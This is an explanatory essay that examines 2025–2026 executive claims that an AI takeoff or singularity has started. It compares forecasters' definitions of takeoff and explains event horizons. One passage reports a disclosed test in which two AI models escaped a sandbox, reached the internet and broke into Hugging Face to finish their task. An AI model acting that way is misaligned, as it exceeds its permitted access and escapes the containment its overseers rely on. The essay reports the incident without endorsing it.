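# Claims that an AI takeoff has already begun: what they mean and how to test them

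## The claims that a takeoff has begun, and the terms they use

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Over the next year and a half the heads and founders of several other AI companies made similar statements, and by November 2026 Elon Musk was writing that superintelligence had arrived.

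In AI forecasting, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which AI sharply speeds up progress. Forecasters disagree about when it starts and ends. The rival hypothesis, continued progress, is that AI keeps improving, perhaps quickly, but without self-sustaining acceleration. Fast improvement is consistent with both hypotheses, so it can't by itself show which is right.

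### The vocabulary

An intelligence explosion is runaway growth in AI ability that comes from AI systems designing better AI systems. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes the passage in full. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument only requires the machine to beat people at designing machines, which is why people who now claim a takeoff talk so much about automating AI research.

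Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion. AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. In the strict sense of the term, no human takes part. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the industry had not reached that point by August 2026, since humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

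Superintelligence means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A chess program that outplays every human doesn't qualify, because it is better at only one task. Journalists often use a looser standard, such as "intellect beyond human capability" in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026).

"Singularity" is the vaguest of these words. In more careful use, it means a period of technological change so fast that earlier ways of predicting the future stop working, a sense the writer Vernor Vinge made familiar in 1993. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book popularised the term, expected human-level AI around 2029 and something like a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The executives mostly use it to mean takeoff.

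Claims also differ in how far along they say the takeoff is. Saying that a takeoff has begun means only that it has started; it may be only one percent complete and may still stall. Saying that it is under way also means that the mechanism is running now, so its effects should show up in current measurements. A complete takeoff would mean that the end state, usually taken to be superintelligence, already exists. Speakers switch between these meanings, sometimes within one speech.

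### Altman and Zuckerberg, summer 2025

Altman asserted less than his opening sentence suggests. His only claim about superintelligence was that humanity was close to building it, and he noted that robots were not yet walking the streets and people still died of disease. His evidence was that AI systems were already smarter than people in many ways, that hundreds of millions of people relied on ChatGPT every day, that agents (AI programs that carry out work over many steps) could do real cognitive work, and that scientists reported being two or three times more productive than before AI. The productivity figure is a measure of uplift, the factor by which AI raises the output of the people who use it. Altman gave no source for the figure, and even if it is correct, it does not measure how much faster AI itself was improving.

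The essay comes closest to describing a takeoff when it discusses AI research. Altman argued that existing tools will help people find further insights and build better AI systems. He conceded that this was not the same as an AI autonomously rewriting its own code, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described other feedback loops, in which money earned from AI was paying for more computing infrastructure and robots might one day build other robots. He presented the speed-up as a conditional, writing that if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress would obviously be different. Overall, he claimed that a process had begun and was at an early stage, with humans still doing the improving.

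Writing in Fortune that month, Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, similarly read the essay as a statement about researchers using AI to build more capable AI, and reported that others were accusing Altman of hype. The blogger prinz (2026), in *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, dates the essay to 10 June and thinks Altman meant something more specific. OpenAI had released a coding agent called Codex on 16 May 2025, and prinz considers it the first step towards a fully automated AI researcher, which OpenAI later said it wanted by March 2028. This reading is plausible and fits the importance Altman gave to AI research, but it remains a guess because the essay never mentions Codex and prinz infers the project's starting date from circumstantial evidence.

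Later that summer Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, wrote that his company had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" (quoted by prinz). In that sentence he names no system and gives no measurement. The word "glimpses" makes the claim modest, and "begun" puts the process at its very start.

### Musk in January 2026

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the AI company xAI, used stronger wording. On 4 January 2026 he posted "We have entered the Singularity" on X, the social network he owns. The date comes from the blog Pa Rock's Ramble (2026). Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric cars, quotes the post alongside another in which Musk named 2026 the year of the singularity. He gave some reasons on a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, where he described the singularity as a point of no return and said that better algorithms, chips and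 data were making AI grow exponentially (LaPresse, 7 January 2026).

Other remarks from the same month make it fairly clear that Musk meant the singularity was just beginning. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said he expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. On 31 January he reacted to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another, with the words "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). The Star reported the Davos remark under the headline *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026), but its article explains the singularity as the moment when AI exceeds human intelligence, which Musk had placed in the future.

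### Clark's essay and Altman's podcast

In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Claude's developer Anthropic, wrote in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". He defined fully automated AI R&D as research and development with no human involved, in which a frontier model trains its own successor. He put the chance of reaching it by the end of 2028 at about 60%, gave 30% for 2027, and did not expect it in 2026. If it has not happened by the end of 2028, he wrote, today's technology probably has some fundamental deficiency that human inventors will have to repair.

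Most of Clark's evidence came from public benchmarks. On SWE-Bench, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. The evaluation group METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that the AI completes half of the time. Time horizons rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up the training code of a small language model. They achieved a 2.9-fold speed-up in May 2025 and a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A human researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

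Clark also reported weaker results. When researchers asked AI agents to fine-tune small models, the agents' versions scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions made by human teams. He didn't think AI could yet invent radically new ideas either, but he argued that AI research seldom needs them, because most of it consists of making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He concluded that AI could automate much of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but left open how much of AI *research* it could automate. In his view, the process was under way but had not yet reached its goal. The benchmarks support the claim that AI can do many parts of the work, but they are weaker evidence of how much this speeds up AI development as a whole.

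Two months after saying "started", Altman said "We're now, like, in the singularity" on an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The headline and the article's explanation of the singularity as the point where AI can improve itself both go further than the words ABC quotes, in which Altman mentions neither an arrival nor self-improvement. He says that he and his colleagues are now living in what they used to discuss at lunch without taking it very seriously, and that he expects it to be hugely positive. He is claiming that something is under way, but he gives no evidence for this in the quoted remarks.

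Reporters connected the remark with an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a few days earlier. During a test, two of its models had escaped a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them finish the test. Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" under a post about this and other recent advances. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed. Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would also require the AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that humans had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. That seems right about the incident, but it doesn't address the weaker claim that AI has begun to speed up its own development. A model's escape from a sandbox is evidence about how well people can control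 AI, but only weak evidence about how fast AI is developing.

Other laboratory heads used softer terms. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used "the AI exponential", according to Axios. Marcus thought the claims by Altman and Musk were laughable but conceded that "foothills" was safer.

### October and November 2026

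On 17 October 2026 Clark gave a lecture to economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund meeting in Bangkok. He published the text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He defined his term, which few of the others had done: in a singularity, AI speeds up scientific and technical progress as a whole so much that humans struggle to keep up. He then said that "this year we have gained convincing evidence that it has now begun". In his introduction to the text he refers to "early stages", but a few lines into the lecture he says flatly, "The singularity is here". The strength of the claim therefore varies even in Clark's own words, and in his more careful sentences he claims only that the singularity has begun.

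This claim also differed from the one in May, because the lecture was about science in general and the essay was about AI building AI. Clark said that Anthropic's researchers now produced almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He cited AI work on the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, the Jacobian conjecture and several of the mathematician Paul Erdős's open problems, often with the AI supplying a core insight. He also cited viruses that researchers had designed with AI and drugs already in trials, and said that AI systems could increasingly operate laboratory equipment on their own. He stressed that much of this work came from the same general-purpose models. He called the results "first signs", which is a fair description. They show AI contributing at the frontier of several fields, but they don't measure how fast science as a whole is moving, and lines of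 code are a poor proxy for discoveries.

A bigger result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on it with Claude for roughly six weeks, and the proof-checking program Lean confirmed it. Two days later Musk replied to the science presenter Liv Boeree on X: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." *Elon Musk* (Mark, 2026), on an investment blog, and *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), on a web forum, both quote the reply. The Israeli news site Walla, in *הסופר-אינטליגנציה כבר כאן* ("Superintelligence is already here"), reported it as a reaction to the proof. On the same day Musk also welcomed his readers to the singularity because of a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's self-driving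 software.

Of these statements, only Musk's reply to Boeree asserts that an end state exists. The proof does not establish this. It shows that AI guided by a mathematician can settle one of the hardest questions in one field, but superintelligence requires the same across nearly all fields, including driving and laboratory work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) noted that humans still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies for the November results. Lichtenberg's *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (2026) reported that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, responded to the same proof on the same day but wrote only that superintelligence "is arriving". Wang said the remaining obstacles were know-how in particular domains, "plumbing" and experimentation.

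### Commercial interest

All of these speakers had a financial stake in AI. Altman's essay described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company. Musk's podcast appearance coincided with the close of a $20 billion funding round for xAI, and in February SpaceX bought xAI ahead of an expected stock market listing, as Fortune reported. Anthropic went public on 19 November, a month after Clark's lecture (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to Lichtenberg. Marcus argues that outlandish claims are practically part of a chief executive's job. Musk's record gives this some support. He predicted artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level ability in all areas, for 2025 and then moved the date to 2026, as Electrek points out.

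The speakers' interests don't make their claims false. If an executive would say that the takeoff has started whether or not it has, his saying so is little evidence either way, and the claim rests on whatever other evidence he gives. Clark's benchmark scores would be equally good or bad evidence if an academic with no shares in Anthropic had collected them. Claiming that a takeoff has begun can also work against a company's interests. Giella reports that after Wang's post, a member of Congress called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which an AI company would not normally want.

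Four questions help establish what would have to be true for a takeoff claim to hold. Has AI progress sped up compared with some stated earlier period? If so, did AI cause the speed-up, or would more money, chips and researchers have produced it anyway? Does the speed-up sustain itself, with each gain bringing the next one sooner, or does it fade as the easy improvements run out? And what would count as the end of the takeoff?

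## What "takeoff" means in AI forecasting

Forecasters disagree about when a takeoff starts and ends partly because they use the word to mean an event, an interval or a rate. In aviation, these are the moment the wheels leave the runway, the climb to cruising height and the speed of the climb. Altman meant an event when he wrote that the takeoff had started. A forecaster who expects a three-year takeoff means an interval, which needs an end as well as a start. People often use "fast takeoff" to mean a short interval, although it sounds like a rate.

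AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the criteria for a takeoff are generally ambiguous. Several forecasters have proposed stricter definitions, some based on what AI can do and others on changes in the economy or technology.

### Takeoff measured by AI's abilities

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic definition of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Takeoff starts when a machine reaches human-level general intelligence and ends when a machine is radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to the book, defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries.

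These categories are too wide to separate the views that forecasters hold today. Someone who expects superintelligence one year after human-level AI and someone who expects it after eight years would both be classed as expecting a moderate takeoff. The start is also hard to date, because AI overtakes people at different tasks in different years. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, adds that people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a year or two often mean a milder version of it. A milder definition puts the start of the takeoff earlier and so makes it longer, even if the expected course of events stays the same.

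In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). At a point he calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort, and recursive self-improvement takes hold.

Some feedback exists long before the crossover. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google improving its search engine so that people find things 10% faster. If Google's own staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives only 1.0005 times as fast. So the fact that AI companies use their own AI doesn't show that a takeoff has started, since it matters how much of the work the AI does.

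Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%. This period ends at about the point where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson chose the earlier period because he thought more depended on how quickly AI would go from having a huge impact to matching people. He expected the step from there to superintelligence to take less than a year.

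Davidson defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, that includes working out how to fix a leak but not the physical work of fixing it. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would profit from adapting their work to use the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. AI *automates* the task only if there are also enough chips to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. An AI that could readily perform half of all cognitive tasks would automate almost none of them if there were only enough chips to run one copy.

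Davidson admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. At 5%, a single success such as driverless cars could set off a "takeoff", and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He calculates that at 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, since roughly half of world income goes to labour.

He estimates the length of the takeoff from the extra effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) needed to train the more capable AI and the rate at which effective compute grows. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much as AI able to do 20% of them. If effective compute in the largest training run grew about threefold a year, as he expected without help from AI, that increase would take eight years. A fuller economic model gave twelve years without AI's help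 and five years with it. When he ran simulations that varied the uncertain assumptions, the median was about three years, with a tenth of the results under ten months and another tenth over twelve years.

The forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* use milestones instead of percentages. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes these four:

- An Automated Coder (AC) can do all of an AI company's coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
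- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the company's AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, explain that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses the best humans by twice as much as the best humans surpass the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

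The group measures takeoff as the time from either an automated coder (AC) or a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *AI 2027*, getting from automated coding to superintelligence takes about a year, as Eli Lifland explains in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

Each milestone also has a more exact test, framed as a thought experiment. Suppose the AI were placed in a present-day AI company. An AC would have to do the coding as fast as the company's human coders could without AI, using at most 5% of the company's computing power. A SAR would also need research taste, meaning skill at choosing research directions and learning from experiments. It would have to use 1% of the computing power to match a research staff in which everyone was as good as the best researcher. A TED-AI, given the resources of a large technology company and three months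 to prepare, would have to be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. For ASI, the group measures ability in standard deviations above the median professional. If the best human is four above, an ASI must be twelve above.

The ladder separates coding from research, which the takeoff claims often conflate. A company could automate all its coding and still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running. Clark's figure for the growth in Anthropic's code output is therefore relevant to the AC milestone, but it provides little evidence about how close the company is to a SAR.

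### Takeoff measured by its effects

Davidson's longer *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact. Fast progress in capabilities makes a fast impact more likely, but the two can happen at different speeds. Regulation could keep very capable AI out of most of the economy for decades. Impact could also take off more suddenly than capabilities, for example if adoption delays shorten as AI becomes more capable.

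The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known impact test in 2018. He called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate that doubles it roughly every 24 years.

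The four-year period has to end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, because if output doubles in one year, it also doubles over any four-year period that includes that year. Christiano expected the same pattern at other speeds, with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

This test concerns whether economic growth passes through an intermediate stage or jumps. It gives no start or end date and doesn't mention AI. Davidson expresses the idea as ratios between successive doubling times. If world output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of four or more a fast takeoff and a ratio of two or less a slow one.

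By that standard, a fast takeoff would be a sharper acceleration than any in roughly the last 900 years. In the data Davidson used, the four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between two and three, and every later doubling through 2019 had a ratio below two. He adds that AI Impacts found a plausible case of a ratio above four around the agricultural revolution.

Davidson also measures AI's impact more simply, by how long world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate, and 20% because he expects people to be struggling to keep up by then. Recovery from a war or disaster doesn't count. If growth accelerates this much with no other convincing cause, he thinks it would be reasonable to credit AI with most of the acceleration.

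However, world output can lag far behind AI's capabilities. In Davidson's growth model, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if the amount of machinery and buildings and the level of technology stay the same. This is because thinking cannot replace physical inputs, such as those needed to build a house. Davidson therefore gives capabilities more weight in his forecasts, although he concedes that they are harder to measure.

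Cotra measures takeoff by the speed of progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft over roughly the last 20 years. She then asks how many years of progress at that pace these fields will make in one calendar year. A value of 1 means the pace hasn't changed, and a value of 10 means the fields make a decade's progress in a year.

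To compare people's views, Cotra supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in these fields. On the fast view, AI then improves itself through software alone and becomes vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology changes little during that time, but then makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI also has to automate physical work such as making chips before the feedback begins, so the acceleration is more gradual and some of it happens earlier. On a third view, which she suspects most sceptics about AI risk hold, research gets modestly faster or just avoids slowing down, and there is no takeoff.

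Cotra's measure is a rate, and she sets no value at which takeoff begins, so anyone who wants a start date has to choose a threshold. The measure would also miss much of what happens inside AI companies. In a footnote to the same post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she says that a graph of AI's cognitive abilities would rise rapidly but smoothly from 2026 to 2029. She prefers to measure physical technology because it better shows how a takeoff would feel to people outside those companies.

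### How a slow takeoff can be very fast

A slow takeoff in Christiano's sense requires world output to double in four years, which means average growth of 19% a year. By comparison, according to Davidson, world growth last averaged more than 5% over a five-year period in 1974. In Cotra's slow view, the world becomes unrecognisable within years of science being automated.

"Slow" in this debate mostly means smooth. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that the word is misleading, since a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one. In Davidson's framework, if the difficulty of building AGI stays fixed, a smoother path reaches it sooner because the weaker systems along the way speed up research. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the smooth case to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but still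 steep.

AI could develop gradually and still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI grows steadily from a very small share of the economy but has no major effect on total output until it is about to become transformative, when output rises sharply.

A reply under *A slow takeoff might still look fast* works out when this would happen. It assumes that AI can fully substitute for people, so world output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then comes when AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, which takes the total from 2 units to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 100% of human output. That alone nearly doubled the total, and ordinary growth in human output more than makes up the difference, so the takeoff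 counts as slow.

This result depends on AI output tripling each year. If it instead grew tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling of total output would start when AI output was an eighth of human output. In the four years before that, AI would have raised total output by only about an eighth, so the takeoff would count as fast. In both cases, AI output grows smoothly and exponentially.

Someone who expects a slow takeoff can still expect it soon. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. Superintelligence that soon would leave no time for a four-year doubling to come first.

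### One invented history under every definition

The differences are easier to see with a single set of events. The following dates are invented and are not a forecast:

- July 2026: AI doubles the pace of AI research.
- January 2027: AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks.
- July 2027: A company builds an Automated Coder.
- January 2028: The company builds a Superhuman AI Researcher, so AI research no longer needs people.
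- July 2028: AI matches the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does them.
- July 2029: Superintelligence arrives.
- 2030: World growth reaches 5%, and physical technology makes two years of progress in one.
- 2032 to 2035: World output grows by 12%, 16%, 21% and 28% in successive years, so it doubles between January 2032 and January 2036.
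- 2038: World output doubles within a single year for the first time.

| Definition | Takeoff starts | Takeoff ends | Length or verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI sharply speeds up AI research | July 2026 | No end given | No length |
| Davidson, share of tasks | January 2027 | July 2028 | 18 months |
| AI Futures Project, from AC | July 2027 | July 2029 | 2 years |
| AI Futures Project, from SAR | January 2028 | July 2029 | 18 months |
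| Bostrom | July 2028 | July 2029 | 1 year ("moderate") |
| Davidson, economic growth | 2030 | 2034 | About 4 years |
| Cotra | 2030, if the threshold is two years of progress per year | No end given | A rate, still rising |
| Christiano | No start given; the four-year doubling begins in January 2032 | No end given; the doubling is complete in January 2036 | "Slow" |

In this history, the possible start dates for takeoff range from July 2026 to January 2032, even if everyone agrees on the facts. In August 2028, people using different definitions could correctly say that takeoff had just finished (Davidson's share of tasks), was about half over (the AI Futures Project, counting from AC), had only just begun (Bostrom) or had not started (economic growth). If they argued about whether "the takeoff has begun", they would be disagreeing only about what "takeoff" means.

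Christiano's test gives the oddest result, classing this history as slow even though AI goes from matching the top experts to superintelligence in a year. He expected weaker AI to transform the economy before very powerful AI existed, but here superintelligence arrives two and a half years before the four-year doubling begins. The test can show that growth accelerated in stages, but not that the most important change in AI came before any of them.

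### Recognising a start when it happens

Of these starting points, a speed-up in AI research would be among the easiest to notice as it happened. A company could detect it within months if it had a reliable record of its earlier pace. The company could also recognise an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly when it arrived, because both depend on what the AI can do at that moment. Outsiders would have to rely on what the company disclosed. Even insiders would have to use their judgement, since no company is likely to switch off all its AI for a few months to see how well its engineers work without it.

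Davidson's 20% threshold is harder to observe. He knows of no straightforward way to measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI can do, and he counts a task as one AI can "readily" do if organisations could make the necessary changes over the following year. The clearest proof would be trillions of dollars in extra output, which would come only after the threshold. People would probably disagree for similar reasons about whether AI had reached human level, and if Bostrom's fast takeoff followed, it would end before they agreed.

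The economic and physical measures can mostly identify the start of a takeoff only after it has happened. In the invented history, 12% growth in 2032 would make it obvious that something remarkable was happening, but Christiano's test would not have a result until 2036. Measuring Cotra's rate would require a few years of data, because discoveries in batteries or materials don't arrive evenly. If the fast view is right, her measure would give almost no warning, since physical technology would hardly change until vastly superhuman AI already existed.

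Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment but still finds it useful to speak of a point where it has clearly begun. By then people would be less and less involved in the process, progress would be accelerating, and observers would expect it to keep accelerating through what would previously have taken many years. Observers could check the first two conditions at the time, but the third is a forecast.

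If takeoff is the interval between two milestones, a claim that it has begun includes a forecast that the second milestone will be reached. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the intelligence explosion peters out after the SAR milestone, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available. Davidson's estimates of takeoff length include only simulations in which AI reaches 100% automation by 2100. If an Automated Coder arrived in 2027 and superintelligence followed in 2029, forecasters would later call the Automated Coder the start of a takeoff, but if progress stalled in 2028, they would consider the same system a very good programming tool.

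## What "event horizon" means, and whether crossing one can be observed

When Altman wrote that humanity was past the event horizon, he borrowed a term from black hole physics. Nothing that crosses a black hole's event horizon can come back out, and nobody outside can see what happens beyond it. Some writers on AI use the phrase for a time beyond which nobody can foresee events, and others use it for a point after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out. Either can be true without the other. An asteroid a minute from impact can't be stopped but is easy to predict, while next year's share prices are hard to predict even though people's decisions set them.

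### Event horizons in physics

A black hole's event horizon is the boundary of the region from which light never escapes. It is hard to find because whether a ray of light ever escapes depends on everything the ray will meet, including matter that has not arrived yet. In *Physical observability of horizons*, Matt Visser (2014) concludes that deciding whether an event horizon exists here and now requires knowing the whole history of the universe, including the infinite future.

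Visser illustrates this with a laboratory at the centre of a huge hollow shell of dust. The shell's gravity cancels out everywhere inside it, so the laboratory's instruments detect only empty space. The shell then falls inwards until it reaches its Schwarzschild radius, where it forms a black hole and light inside that radius can no longer get out. Suppose this happens just as the laboratory finishes an experiment.

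Light that left the edge of the laboratory when the experiment began could escape only if it got beyond the Schwarzschild radius before the shell fell through it. With distances measured in light-travel time, the light is too late whenever 2m > R + T, where 2m is the Schwarzschild radius, R is the radius of the laboratory and T is the length of the experiment. For a one-hour experiment in a small laboratory, the Schwarzschild radius has to be just over one light-hour, or about 1.1 billion kilometres, which requires a shell with the mass of about 365 million Suns.

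If light that left at the start of the experiment was too late to escape, so was all the light that left afterwards. The laboratory was therefore inside the event horizon the whole time, and no measurement of the space inside the laboratory could have revealed this. Someone looking out of a window might have seen the shell coming, but would still have had to predict that it would keep falling.

Later events can also undo a horizon. Visser imagines a second shell, made of dust with negative mass, that follows the first one in and cancels its gravity. No such dust is known, but it roughly imitates the way black holes are thought to evaporate. The black hole then disappears, and the event horizon is not where a physicist who knew only about the first shell would have put it. A third shell could change its location again.

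Physicists who want a boundary they can measure use the apparent horizon instead. Normally, a flash of light sent outwards from the surface of a sphere spreads over a larger and larger area. Inside an apparent horizon, gravity is so strong that the area shrinks even though the light is aimed outwards. In the simplest case, the boundary lies where 2m/r equals 1, with r the distance from the centre. A laboratory of ordinary size can measure this ratio, though a measurement at a single point would not be enough. The stretching and squeezing of objects by gravity gives 2m/r³, the angle between two plumb lines gives r, and multiplying 2m/r³ by r² gives 2m/r.

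*Apparent horizon as a membrane* (2025) notes that computer simulations of black holes locate apparent horizons for this reason. Visser (2024) argues in *Black Holes, Cauchy Horizons, and Mass Inflation* that a long-lived apparent horizon is "good enough" to define a black hole. The apparent horizon and the event horizon coincide only if the black hole never changes. Astronomers have seen gas fall into suspected black holes without the burst of radiation it would give off on hitting a solid surface. This is evidence that some one-way boundary existed while they were watching, but it can't show that nothing will ever come back out.

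### A limit of prediction

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Like Good, he thought such minds could build still more intelligent ones. He compared the change to the arrival of humans, who can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can try out ideas in their heads, while other animals often adapt no faster than natural selection. He called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had run into this problem early. They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer to the present.

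Vinge put the wall at superhuman intelligence, and thought that fast progress short of that would bring only "a glut of technical riches". By his definition, Altman could not have been past the horizon in June 2025, because he wrote in the same essay that superintelligence had yet to be built.

Vinge listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace within months instead of decades. If no singularity was coming, he expected computer hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Observers can check all of these predictions, but the symptoms would show only that the singularity was approaching. He expected the event that set it off to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers responsible.

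The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Three Major Singularity Schools*, complained that people were mashing several ideas together. He separated Vinge's event horizon from two other schools of thought and gave each a modest and a strong version:

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive. |
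| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. | Nobody can predict anything about that future without being as smart as those minds. |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one other of similar size, and superintelligence follows rapidly. |

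The modest claims support each other, but the strong ones tend to conflict. Extending a smooth curve to 2099 means predicting a world that would be unpredictable if the strong event-horizon claim were true. The curve would also be too slow for an intelligence explosion. Altman combined the event-horizon and smooth-curve claims in one essay, where he followed "past the event horizon" with dated forecasts and described progress as "one smooth curve". Clark titled his Bangkok lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, quoted Vinge's line about discarding models, and then told his audience what to expect. Since both made predictions, neither can have meant the strong version of Vinge's claim.

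The strong version is doubtful anyway. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as it did. But a weak player who can't predict its moves can still be very confident that it will win. Knowing a smarter mind's goals and what physics allows may be enough to predict some results without predicting the steps.

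If AI has already pushed the world past a point where prediction fails, forecasts about AI and its effects should now be no better than chance. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability they gave and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. Past the horizon, nobody should reliably do better than someone who always answers 50%, or someone who just uses how often similar things happened before.

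Ten-year technology forecasts were often bad long before modern AI, and forecasts for next week may stay good through almost any change, so a fair test would compare how far ahead forecasters can beat chance now with how far ahead they could in, say, 2020. If that distance had shrunk from five years to six months, Vinge's wall would be getting closer. Forecasts that are consistently wrong in one direction wouldn't count as evidence of a wall, because a forecaster who learns that milestones keep arriving in half the expected time can correct for it.

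Altman's essay provides one small piece of evidence. He wrote that 2026 would likely bring AI systems that could figure out novel insights, and the mathematical results of 2026 support this forecast. If he had already passed a limit of prediction when he wrote it in June 2025, the forecast should have been right only by luck.

### A point of no return

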